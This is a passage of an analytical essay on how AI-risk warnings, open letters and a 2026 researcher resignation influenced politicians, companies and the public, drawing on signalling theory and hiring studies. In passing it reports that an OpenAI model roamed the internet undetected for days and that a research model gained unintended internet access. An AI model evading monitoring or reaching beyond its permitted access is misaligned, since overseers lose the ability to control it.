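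The figures for Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma are less certain. Lichtenberg doesn't say where they came from, and a note on the article says that Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor checked the information. paddo says Coxon's audience was 28 times Leike's, but that is 169 million divided by 6.1 million, so it may not be independent confirmation. Still, the gap is so wide that such errors wouldn't matter much. If Leike's true figure were three times as high, Coxon's would still be about nine times as large.

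The number of views is also higher than the number of people who read the post, because one person can see it more than once and many will have scrolled past.

Across these three departures, attention did not match how much each person gave up. Sharma planned to leave the industry and Leike went to a competitor, yet Sharma got about a sixth as many views.

### What officials gave as their reasons

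The next table uses the four grades of policy response. It includes the New York City Council's plan to hear from Coxon, which began with his resignation.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Grade | Main reasons or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Senator Sanders asks three companies to pause | Remark | Break-ins, AI-made viruses, the employees' letter, the companies' own promises |
| 10 August | 19 House members ask for hearings | Remark | Break-ins, job losses |
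| 3 September | Sanders and Representative Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | Formal proposal | Break-ins, AI-made viruses, the companies' own promises |
| 9 September | Members of Congress comment on the warnings | Remark | Coxon's resignation and the break-ins |
| 16 September | Date set for a private Senate briefing | Briefing | The Hugging Face break-in and wider dangers |
| 5 October | Date set for Coxon's testimony in New York City | Hearing | Coxon's warning |

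Sanders (2026) made the clearest use of the employees' letter when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He quoted the signers' warning about losing control and pointed out that they included top scientists at those companies. That made the employees' letter useful to him in a way an outside critic's warning would not have been. He also made the employees' letter sound stronger than it was by describing the tools the signers wanted as "a pause button" and then asking the companies to pause at once.

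Sanders was already convinced of the danger before the July letter. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* describes an April event at which he cited the 2023 extinction statement and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger. The letter gave him a more recent statement to cite.

Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), on the same day as Sanders, urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They described how OpenAI's model had roamed the internet undetected for days and how Anthropic had missed three incidents for months. They also cited chief executives' predictions of mass unemployment. They did not mention the employees' letter, although it was less than two weeks old and would have supported their case.

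Sanders and Casar then worked together on the strongest proposal of the period, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention the letter either. Sanders's office published it five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

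The letter was more successful at spreading the phrase "pace the frontier", which New York state legislators borrowed on 4 September for their own appeal to companies.

Lawmakers' remarks on 9 September followed Coxon's post so quickly that it almost certainly prompted them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Senator Chris Murphy accused companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Don Beyer hoped that "warnings like these" would persuade colleagues to regulate AI quickly. Representative Ted Lieu renewed an earlier push for an AI kill switch. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Representative Lori Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee advanced models, and mentioned both the break-ins and researchers' resignations.

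Ted Cruz's remark is better evidence that the post reached people beyond the usual critics. Cruz, one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Lohmann's reasoning about discounting committed campaigners implies that alarm from Cruz is more informative than alarm from Sanders, although Cruz only made a remark.

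Coxon's influence on the Senate briefing is less clear. Common Dreams credits Axios with reporting the plan on 9 September, the day after he resigned. Sanders had lined up Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, he wanted them to discuss "the recent incident". Coxon was not one of the speakers, and Sanders had probably started planning before the resignation, since he is unlikely to have arranged three prominent speakers within a day.

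New York City's invitation is the only response in the table that clearly depended on Coxon, because the council wanted to hear from him specifically. But a city council has little power over how companies train frontier models.

### The chief executives and the White House

Company leaders were also moving towards a slowdown before Coxon left. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and in July Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. He described the Hugging Face break-in as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

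Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded directly to Coxon. paddo quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and adds that Amodei published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Amodei called for an industry slowdown that month, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In a November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. He titled the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reusing a phrase from the July letter.

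On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. The accord came two months after the letter and three weeks after the resignation. Judging by the timing, either could have contributed to it, as could the break-ins or conversations like Altman's that had begun earlier. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The order is binding on the agencies, but only on what they call the technology.

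### Break-ins, data centres and a share sale

The break-ins are the strongest reason to doubt that the letter or the resignation influenced what politicians did. They may have helped prompt both acts while separately alarming politicians, as ChatGPT may have done in 2023. The signers published their letter a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Coxon wrote that "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

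Public hostility to data centres had been growing for months. Lichtenberg cites three polling and tracking organisations that found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By the time Coxon posted, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity prices. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict projects.

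Anger about data centres made it safer for a politician to criticise AI companies for any reason, even though people who dislike data centres need not believe that AI will kill anyone. This explanation fits Cruz's remark rather well. It also fits the fact that Leike's complaint in 2024 didn't cause a similar stir, though one successful post isn't enough evidence to tell how much the public mood contributed.

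Anthropic's coming share sale gave reporters and investors another reason to pay attention. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that the company aimed to list as early as mid-October at a valuation near $2 trillion. David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, wanted the sale halted until someone had investigated "the claims of the whistleblower". Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press. The sale makes the episode look more suspicious to anyone inclined to see it as marketing, but it also raised the value of the shares Coxon gave up.

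### The colleagues who stayed

Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity within the decade, and that executives and senior researchers were more frightened in private than in public. His resignation is good evidence of his own beliefs but hardly any evidence of his colleagues'. Several of them stated their own views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was worried about what AI might become once it could improve itself, but said that the risk from present models was low. He would probably have left out that caveat if he had wanted only to frighten people.

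Two other Anthropic researchers supported the account. Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. If Marks is right, the low resignation rate at AI companies is weaker evidence of calm than it seems, because the senior employees who stayed would be among the most worried.

Axios reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. This counts against the idea that sacrifice made the warning credible, since Hubinger kept his job. The resignation got people's attention, and then a senior employee who had not resigned confirmed the most important part of the warning.

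It isn't obvious whether Hubinger risked much by publishing his post. Axios reported that many people saw it as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing. Saying that your employer can't control its future product would normally be risky weeks before a share sale, and on that view the post is strong evidence of concern. But if investors take the same words as proof of how powerful the product will be, the post carries little risk and may even be beneficial. To judge the risk he thought he was taking, an observer would need to know how Hubinger expected investors and his managers to react.

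Concern is even harder to judge by employment in the case of Paul Christiano, a former government AI safety official. The same week he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, he warned of a possible catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. He evidently thought that a frightened person could reasonably take a role closer to an AI company.

### How repetition makes a claim seem plausible

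Endorsements, news reports and senators' remarks all repeated Coxon's warning within about two days. Lichtenberg suggests this may have been an availability cascade, a process described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When people repeat a fear, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so more people repeat it, and this can continue without any new evidence.

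In an information cascade, people may reason correctly from what others have done and still all end up wrong. An availability cascade involves a plainer mistake, which is to treat one piece of evidence as several. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that most researchers at AI companies fear a catastrophe, and that Coxon's claim ought to triple the odds. The estimate should rise to 25 percent. If the reader then meets the claim four more times and triples the odds each time, it reaches 96 percent, although nothing has changed since the first report. (These numbers are invented.)

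Hubinger, Marks and Benton each knew Anthropic from the inside, so when they spoke after Coxon's post, readers were right to raise the estimate again, though by less than if the three had spoken without prompting. A senator who called the risk frightening, or a website that reported the senator's remark, gave readers no further evidence about what researchers believed.

A cascade can also start almost by accident. Lichtenberg notes that an early post may reach enough people to start one because of an algorithm's timing or because the right account shared it, while an equally good post from someone else gets little attention.

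Polls could help show whether the episode changed what people believed, but only if pollsters had asked similar people the same question shortly before and after 8 September. The surveys Lichtenberg cites concern data centres and predate the post. A Common Dreams headline reports that 63 percent of Americans fear AI could end humanity, but a single figure can't show whether that share rose.

### How observers judged his sincerity

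Few of Coxon's critics accused him of faking his fear. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, came closest to a full case against him but still granted that his fear "seems heartfelt". Goertzel objects that news outlets portrayed Coxon as a programmer alarmed by his own work. According to Goertzel, Coxon already belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and takes the risk of extinction from AI very seriously. Goertzel says that a foundation linked to the movement gave Coxon a scholarship in 2022, before he worked on frontier models, but calls the exact amount "online gossip". Goertzel also thinks that Coxon and his allies planned the resignation for maximum effect.

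If all of that were true, Coxon would be more likely to be sincere, since he would have held the belief for years before it brought him any attention. But his resignation would be weaker evidence about the danger, because he might have resigned whatever he saw at work. This is the problem of the committed campaigner in Lohmann's model. The belief alone doesn't explain his resignation, though, because he worked at the two companies for about three years before he quit, and something presumably changed his mind about staying. Goertzel also describes the movement's standard career advice as joining AI companies to change them from within, which is hard to reconcile with leaving one after four months.

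The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* complained that national coverage hadn't mentioned how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. That is a fair point about his knowledge of the company, since he can't have seen much of it in four months. It has less bearing on his sincerity, because he forfeited all of his Anthropic shares by leaving so soon.

The OpenAI shares he kept are a more obvious weakness, because they give him a financial interest in the industry, and a scandal at Anthropic might help its main rival. But he also criticised OpenAI, arguably more harshly, saying that many people there had not grasped the stakes. Someone trying to raise the value of OpenAI shares would hardly have written that or suggested a temporary ban on improving models. If his warning worked, it would probably make his shares less valuable.

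Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, was the most senior official to reject the warning. He told a conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and described the message as a collection of existing fears in "one well-written tweet". He did not question Coxon's motives, but he expected the free market and cooperation between industry and government to deal with any harm. Michael was not a neutral judge, because the department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and was moving its classified work to other suppliers, but the strength of his argument depends on whether those remedies would work.

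Gary Marcus had no such quarrel with people who worry about AI, and had signed the 2023 pause letter himself. He took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone. Coxon's sacrifice could not refute Marcus or Michael, because they disputed the danger itself and not Coxon's belief in it.

### Two months later

On 9 November, Coxon spoke to about 200 people at Stanford University with the political scientist Rob Reich, who had recently joined an AI advisory group for California's governor. Coxon proposed that an international body monitor AI chips and limit training to 5 percent of their computing power, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). He called political activism "kind of cringe" but thought it was now necessary.

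Coxon doubted that he had achieved much. His post had drawn well over 150 million views and responses from senators of both parties, but he said, "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind." He had a point by his own standard, which was governments acting together to slow AI down. He also thought that most of the public opposed AI for the wrong reasons, such as its effect on the climate. This supports the suspicion that much of his audience was angry about something else.

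Coxon said the companies that had endorsed the July letter paid "lip service" to slowing down because they wanted to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If he was right, the possibility of many resignations had influenced the companies' public statements before he resigned.

The companies' conduct gives his accusation some support. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins, but that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after it had endorsed the letter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company later paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. None of this broke a promise to the signers, because the letter had asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

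## Whether many statements weaken each one

Coxon's warning competed for attention with many other statements about AI. Scientists, economists, AI employees and technology companies published at least seven prominent ones between September 2025 and July 2026, and another appeared nine days after his talk at Stanford. If readers get used to such statements, each new one may have less effect than the last, and organisers trying to increase the pressure could reduce it.

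### Three kinds of dilution

A signature can become weaker evidence of concern when more unworried people sign. In the earlier invented example of likelihood ratios, 60 percent of worried researchers and 20 percent of the others signed a letter, so a signature raised the chance that a researcher was worried from 30 percent to 56 percent. Suppose signing then becomes a habit, and 90 percent of the worried researchers and 60 percent of the others sign the next letter. A signature now raises the chance to only 39 percent. Not signing becomes stronger evidence that a researcher is unworried, because it now lowers the chance to 10 percent instead of 18. A yearly survey could detect this change by privately asking a random sample of researchers how worried they are and which letters they have signed.

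Statements can also get less attention as they multiply, even if every signature means as much as it used to. A fall in news stories or views per statement would suggest this, but only if the statements compared had similar signers, made similar requests and came out in similarly busy news weeks. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could show some legislative staff five older statements and others none, give everyone the same new statement, and compare how many in each group pass it on to their bosses.

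Finally, statements that disagree can cancel each other out. If one letter triples the odds an official gives a claim and an equally credible letter cuts them to a third, the official returns to the original odds. This can happen only if both letters address the same claim. Giving some officials one letter and others both would show whether the letters actually cancel out.

### Five statements in fourteen months

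The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* accepts signatures only from organisations and people "of significant standing or achievement", and its staff review each submission. Ten Nobel laureates had signed when the organisers released it at the start of a UN General Assembly session, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

The Statement on Superintelligence followed a month later, and anyone can sign it. Its first signers spanned an unusually wide political range. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists former Trump aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, and a papal adviser on AI.

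In July 2026, four economists released "We Must Act Now", the statement that Erik Brynjolfsson's co-author refused to sign. Its signers include 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). One is Michael Spence, whose model of job applicants started signalling theory. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* called the text "fairly anodyne" and noted that it made no specific request.

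Eleven days later, technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its signers feared restrictions on the technology, so it isn't a warning about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft had organised the letter and OpenAI signed it late.

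The last of the five, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and is "not a safe AI company". *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) report signer counts from its first week.

| Date | Statement and organiser | Request | Signatures | Source of counts |
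|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines (led by The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety) | An international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026 | Over 200 at launch, later over 300 | The Star; *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 700 at launch, later 134,015 | SpaceDaily; Future of Life Institute |
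| 13 July 2026 | We Must Act Now (four economists) | Study AI's economic effects and build institutions to steer it | Over 200 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| 24 July 2026 | Open Weights and American AI Leadership (Microsoft) | No sweeping restrictions on open-weight models | 25 companies at launch, later 235 | Fortune; Willison |
| 18 November 2026 | The MisAnthropic Statement (Center for AI Safety) | Reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | About 430 after a day, over 1,000 within a week | Frank; Hiscott and Hendrycks |

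Some readers were tired of these statements. Sat Singh devoted an issue of the newsletter Sunshine FM to mocking the July letters, and wondered whether their writers had all discovered the same stationery shop. The satire shows that one writer had had enough and expected readers to laugh, but it does not show that officials had stopped listening.

Singh also makes the testable claim that letters get vaguer as they gain signers. Ten people can agree on a demand, Singh writes, but "the next thousand can agree that somebody should probably look into it." The table doesn't support this, because the most drastic request has the most signers. Singh's claim fits the evidence better within a single group of people. By November 2025, only 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the superintelligence statement, and none was a company leader, according to the Future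 of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for much less, had 1,054 signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on its first day, according to the list that akrolsmir saved.

The employers' endorsements and the summer's break-ins probably explain some of that difference. But AI employees clearly don't sign every statement they partly agree with, so signing hasn't become automatic. A signature from one of the 15 is probably still strong evidence of concern.

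### Attention and official responses

Audience figures for the five statements are scarce. Huang's post of the open-weights letter had passed 11 million views by the afternoon, according to The State of AI. That is more than Jan Leike's 6.1 million in 2024 but far fewer than the 169 million that Coxon's post reached in five days. Huang's fame and the novelty of a first post must account for part of the number, so it is a poor measure of how much people cared about the letter.

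The number of signatures on the superintelligence statement is a rough measure of public attention. The Future of Life Institute collected over four times as many as it had for the 2023 pause letter, although a ban on superintelligence is a bigger request than a six-month pause. This counts against the idea that the public was tired of signing, but the institute may have had more people to ask. Its newsletter has over 70,000 readers, according to Hardin's press release.

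It is hard to find a policy response to these statements that goes beyond a remark. In September 2026 the British politician Darren Jones said the world needed a new multinational treaty on superintelligence, close to what the red lines and superintelligence campaigns had wanted. But City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported his remark while covering the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. The two campaigns may have made the idea familiar, or Jones may have arrived at it separately. In early December, less than a month before the red lines deadline, governments still had no such agreement.

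Anthropic's share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, as Hiscott and Hendrycks acknowledge. Investors had only a day to consider the statement against the company, so the sale was hardly a fair test of the statement's influence. About a hundred people went further than signing and protested in the rain outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the sale, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Both the statement and the protest got international coverage, but neither stopped the sale.

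The fastest reaction to any of the five came from a company that hadn't signed. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic came under pressure for declining to sign the open-weights letter. Three days after the letter appeared, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." This fits the arithmetic above, in which a missing signature becomes more informative as signing becomes normal. It also means a company may sign the next letter just to avoid explaining why it didn't.

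### Do the statements contradict each other?

The open-weights letter and "Pacing the Frontier" came out four days apart. The first asks Washington to leave open-weight models alone, and the second asks it to help develop ways of slowing AI down. These requests seem at odds, though Singh admits that a person can want both. They would conflict if a slowdown had to cover open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI signed one letter and endorsed the other, which suggests that neither committed it to very much.

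Commercial interest predicts many of the open-weights signatures. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the most prominent companies missing at first, lead in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. An official who could have guessed a company's position from its business learns little from its signature. OpenAI's late signature was harder to predict and so more informative, unless OpenAI signed to escape the criticism that Anthropic was getting.

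Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that the signers of the statement against Anthropic include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Both groups can sign because the statement doesn't dispute that AI is dangerous, and its main charge is that Anthropic acts against its own warnings. That can seem reckless to people who believe the warnings and hypocritical to people who don't. The range of signers is therefore good evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but poor evidence that all these people are afraid of AI.

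Some of them also have commercial reasons to dislike the company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which backed the open-weights letter, and Igor Babuschkin runs his own AI company. Officials who believe the charge may give less weight to Amodei's signature on "Pacing the Frontier", but they have no reason to discount the signatures of people at other companies.

### What happened when cover letters became cheap

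No study appears to have measured whether each signed statement on AI risk carries less weight as the number of statements grows. The closest measurements come from hiring, where generative AI suddenly made it easy to write a good cover letter.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs, gave workers on some paid plans a tool that wrote a cover letter with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed about 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from the months before and after the launch. They scored each letter by how closely its keywords matched the job advertisement.

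Access to the tool made applicants' letters more tailored, based on a comparison of the change among workers who had access with the change among workers who didn't. People who had previously written generic letters gained the most, so good and bad applicants' letters became more alike.

According to the November 2026 version of the study, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (the employer contacting the applicant) fell by 52 percent (51 percent in an earlier version), and the link with a job offer disappeared. Employers responded within the first month, and the change lasted until the data ended. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailored letters by about half, and those new to the site by 28 percent. If officials behave similarly, those who have seen the most petitions will be the least impressed by a new one.

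Workers used the tool for only about 17 percent of applications, but the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened for the rest too. It fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for letters written without it. Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, became 22 percent stronger. Letters that took little effort therefore made tailoring count for less in other letters, including some that people had worked hard on, while evidence that was harder to fake counted for more.

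However, OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool came out. Some of the workers who didn't use the site's tool may have used ChatGPT instead, in which case employers were right to doubt their letters too. The figures on employers' behaviour are also less reliable than the finding about the letters, because they compare one market before and after the launch without an unaffected market as a control.

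In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and colleagues had 343 people write job applications or business pitches, first without ChatGPT and then with permission to use it. Each person wrote in one field they knew and one they didn't. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing whether ChatGPT had been allowed. When it was allowed, the judges' errors rose by 4 to 9 percent, and their demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check, rose by 6 to 9 percent.

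Cowgill and colleagues explain this with a simple model:

quality of the pitch = effort + expertise + help from AI + noise

Judges find it harder to tell experts from novices when AI helps both about equally or helps novices somewhat more, but easier when it helps experts much more. This happened with writers from non-English-speaking countries. The experts among them gained more from ChatGPT, and judges became more accurate about these writers.

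The same reasoning applies to signatures. Suppose that at first only 20 percent of worried researchers dare to sign, along with 10 percent of the others, so that a signature raises the chance of worry from 30 percent to 46. Then signing becomes safer, and 80 percent of the worried and 20 percent of the others sign. The chance given a signature rises to 63 percent, because safety mattered most to worried people who had been keeping quiet. Cheaper signing causes dilution only if it attracts the unworried at least as strongly. (These numbers are also invented.)

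Petitions differ from cover letters in other ways. Signing a petition already took only a few minutes in 2023, so the number of petitions has changed recently but the effort of signing one has not. Readers also judge a petition largely by who signed it, whereas most applicants on Freelancer.com are strangers to the employer.

The biggest difference is that most employers who advertise a job intend to fill it. If they stop trusting cover letters, they have to rely more on something else, such as a worker's record. An official who stops trusting petitions can look for evidence of greater sacrifice, such as resignations, but can just as easily stop thinking about AI. The hiring studies therefore support the idea that acts requiring sacrifice stand out when easy ones lose value, but only for an audience that still wants to know the answer.

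### Economists who sign again and again

Economists have been signing public petitions for decades, and the practice has grown more popular, according to *Devided we stand* (2023). In *Economist Petitions* (2010), Hedengren, Klein and Milton collected 35 American examples from 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. They classed 15 as calling for more economic liberty, for example by opposing trade barriers, and 13 as calling for less, for example by supporting a higher minimum wage. The other seven fitted neither group.

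Economists who signed many petitions rarely signed on both sides. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the researchers report that 63 economists had signed at least eight pro-liberty petitions. Together they had signed such petitions 564 times and opposing ones five times. Of the 589 economists who had signed at least three pro-liberty petitions, only one had also signed three opposing petitions.

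An official who knew that an economist had signed eight of these petitions could have predicted the ninth signature without knowing anything about the tax or tariff in question, so the ninth adds almost no information. It can still be sincere, because people with firm principles are predictable. The researchers admire petitions and think signing one is more meaningful than voting.

The study's sorting of the petitions reflects a particular view of liberty, but the researchers say they finished it before looking at who had signed what. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only economists who sign petitions. Economists with mixed views may sign few, so the profession is probably less divided than its petitions suggest. The study also didn't measure whether anyone in government paid less attention as the number of petitions grew.

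Even frequent signers can be selective. David Henderson, one of the three most active signers on the pro-liberty side, wrote on Econlib that he had turned down a fair number of petitions. He once refused to sign one against a tax on California oil producers, although he opposed the tax, because he thought the petition's argument was misleading. Readers could learn more from Henderson's signatures if they could also see his refusals.

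The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Economists' petitions* (2010) that he generally dislikes signing petitions, partly because "I don't understand the game I am playing in doing so." If a signer doesn't know what a signature will communicate, an outsider can hardly be sure either.

AI statements have repeat signers too. At least eight of the 92 people named on the page of the statement against Anthropic are also among the 65 people the red lines campaign profiles, including Max Tegmark, Gary Marcus and the economist Oliver Hart. The overlap is probably larger, because the campaign has over 300 signers. Still, it seems much harder to guess who will sign an AI statement than who will sign a petition about the minimum wage. For example, Thomas Dietterich, who had criticised how the AI Impacts survey framed its questions, signed the statement against Anthropic.

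### What another statement can add

A new statement adds information when it attracts people who had stayed away from the earlier ones, and a former sceptic's signature is stronger evidence of concern than another from someone who has been worried for years. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy* lists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who have long disagreed about how dangerous AI is, among the signers of "We Must Act Now". The New York Times, quoted in Platformer, described two other signers, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, as former AI sceptics.

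But Acemoglu had already signed both the red lines call and the superintelligence statement. Anyone who had read those lists would have been less surprised to see him on a third, although that statement dealt with a different question.

A statement can also be useful without containing new information about AI, because it can create common knowledge, as the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement hoped. Ten worried researchers at one company might each be willing to speak up only if sure that at least five colleagues would do the same. If they keep their worries private, all ten stay silent. Once they see their names together on a public list, each knows that the others are worried and that the others know it too, so they can act together.

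A researcher who has read one statement may not be sure that colleagues noticed it. After a second and third, all widely reported, it is hard to believe that anyone missed them. A repeated statement can therefore make it easier for people to act together, even if it is nearly worthless as evidence of danger. This matters a great deal if AI companies would slow down only when they expected their rivals to do the same.

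Signatures also go out of date. Someone who signed in 2023 was reacting to GPT-4, and a new signature shows what that person thinks of much more capable models.

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the 2023 pause letter from the same organisers. If companies and governments keep ignoring such statements, it may become common knowledge that signing achieves nothing, and worried people may stop signing.

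### If resignations became common

The audience for Coxon's resignation shows that people were still listening to AI warnings after three years of them, but not that statements were still as effective. A resignation might attract more notice because readers were bored with letters, and the break-ins and the anger about data centres also drew attention to Coxon's.

The earlier resignations don't suggest a steady loss of interest either. Mrinank Sharma's post in February 2026 drew fewer views than Leike's had in 2024, but Coxon's later post drew far more than either. Several other safety researchers left in the same week as Sharma, which may have reduced the audience for his post, but three cases are too few to tell.

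More resignations would not automatically make each one weaker evidence of concern. In the earlier invented example, 2 percent of worried researchers and 0.1 percent of the others resigned over AI risk, and 90 percent of those who resigned were worried. If both rates rose fivefold, 90 percent of those who resigned would still be worried, and the total number of resignations would be a better guide to how common worry is. If half of all worried researchers eventually resigned and only 1 percent of the others did, staying would become evidence too, lowering the chance that a researcher was worried from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

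Resignations would be weaker evidence of concern if unworried people also began to resign, perhaps because donors now compensated them for the shares they gave up or because a dramatic exit had become a good way to get speaking invitations.

Attention to repeated statements would probably fade before their value as evidence did. A newspaper has little reason to give the twentieth resignation as much space as the first unless the person leaving has something specific to report, as William Saunders did when he told senators about security weaknesses at OpenAI.
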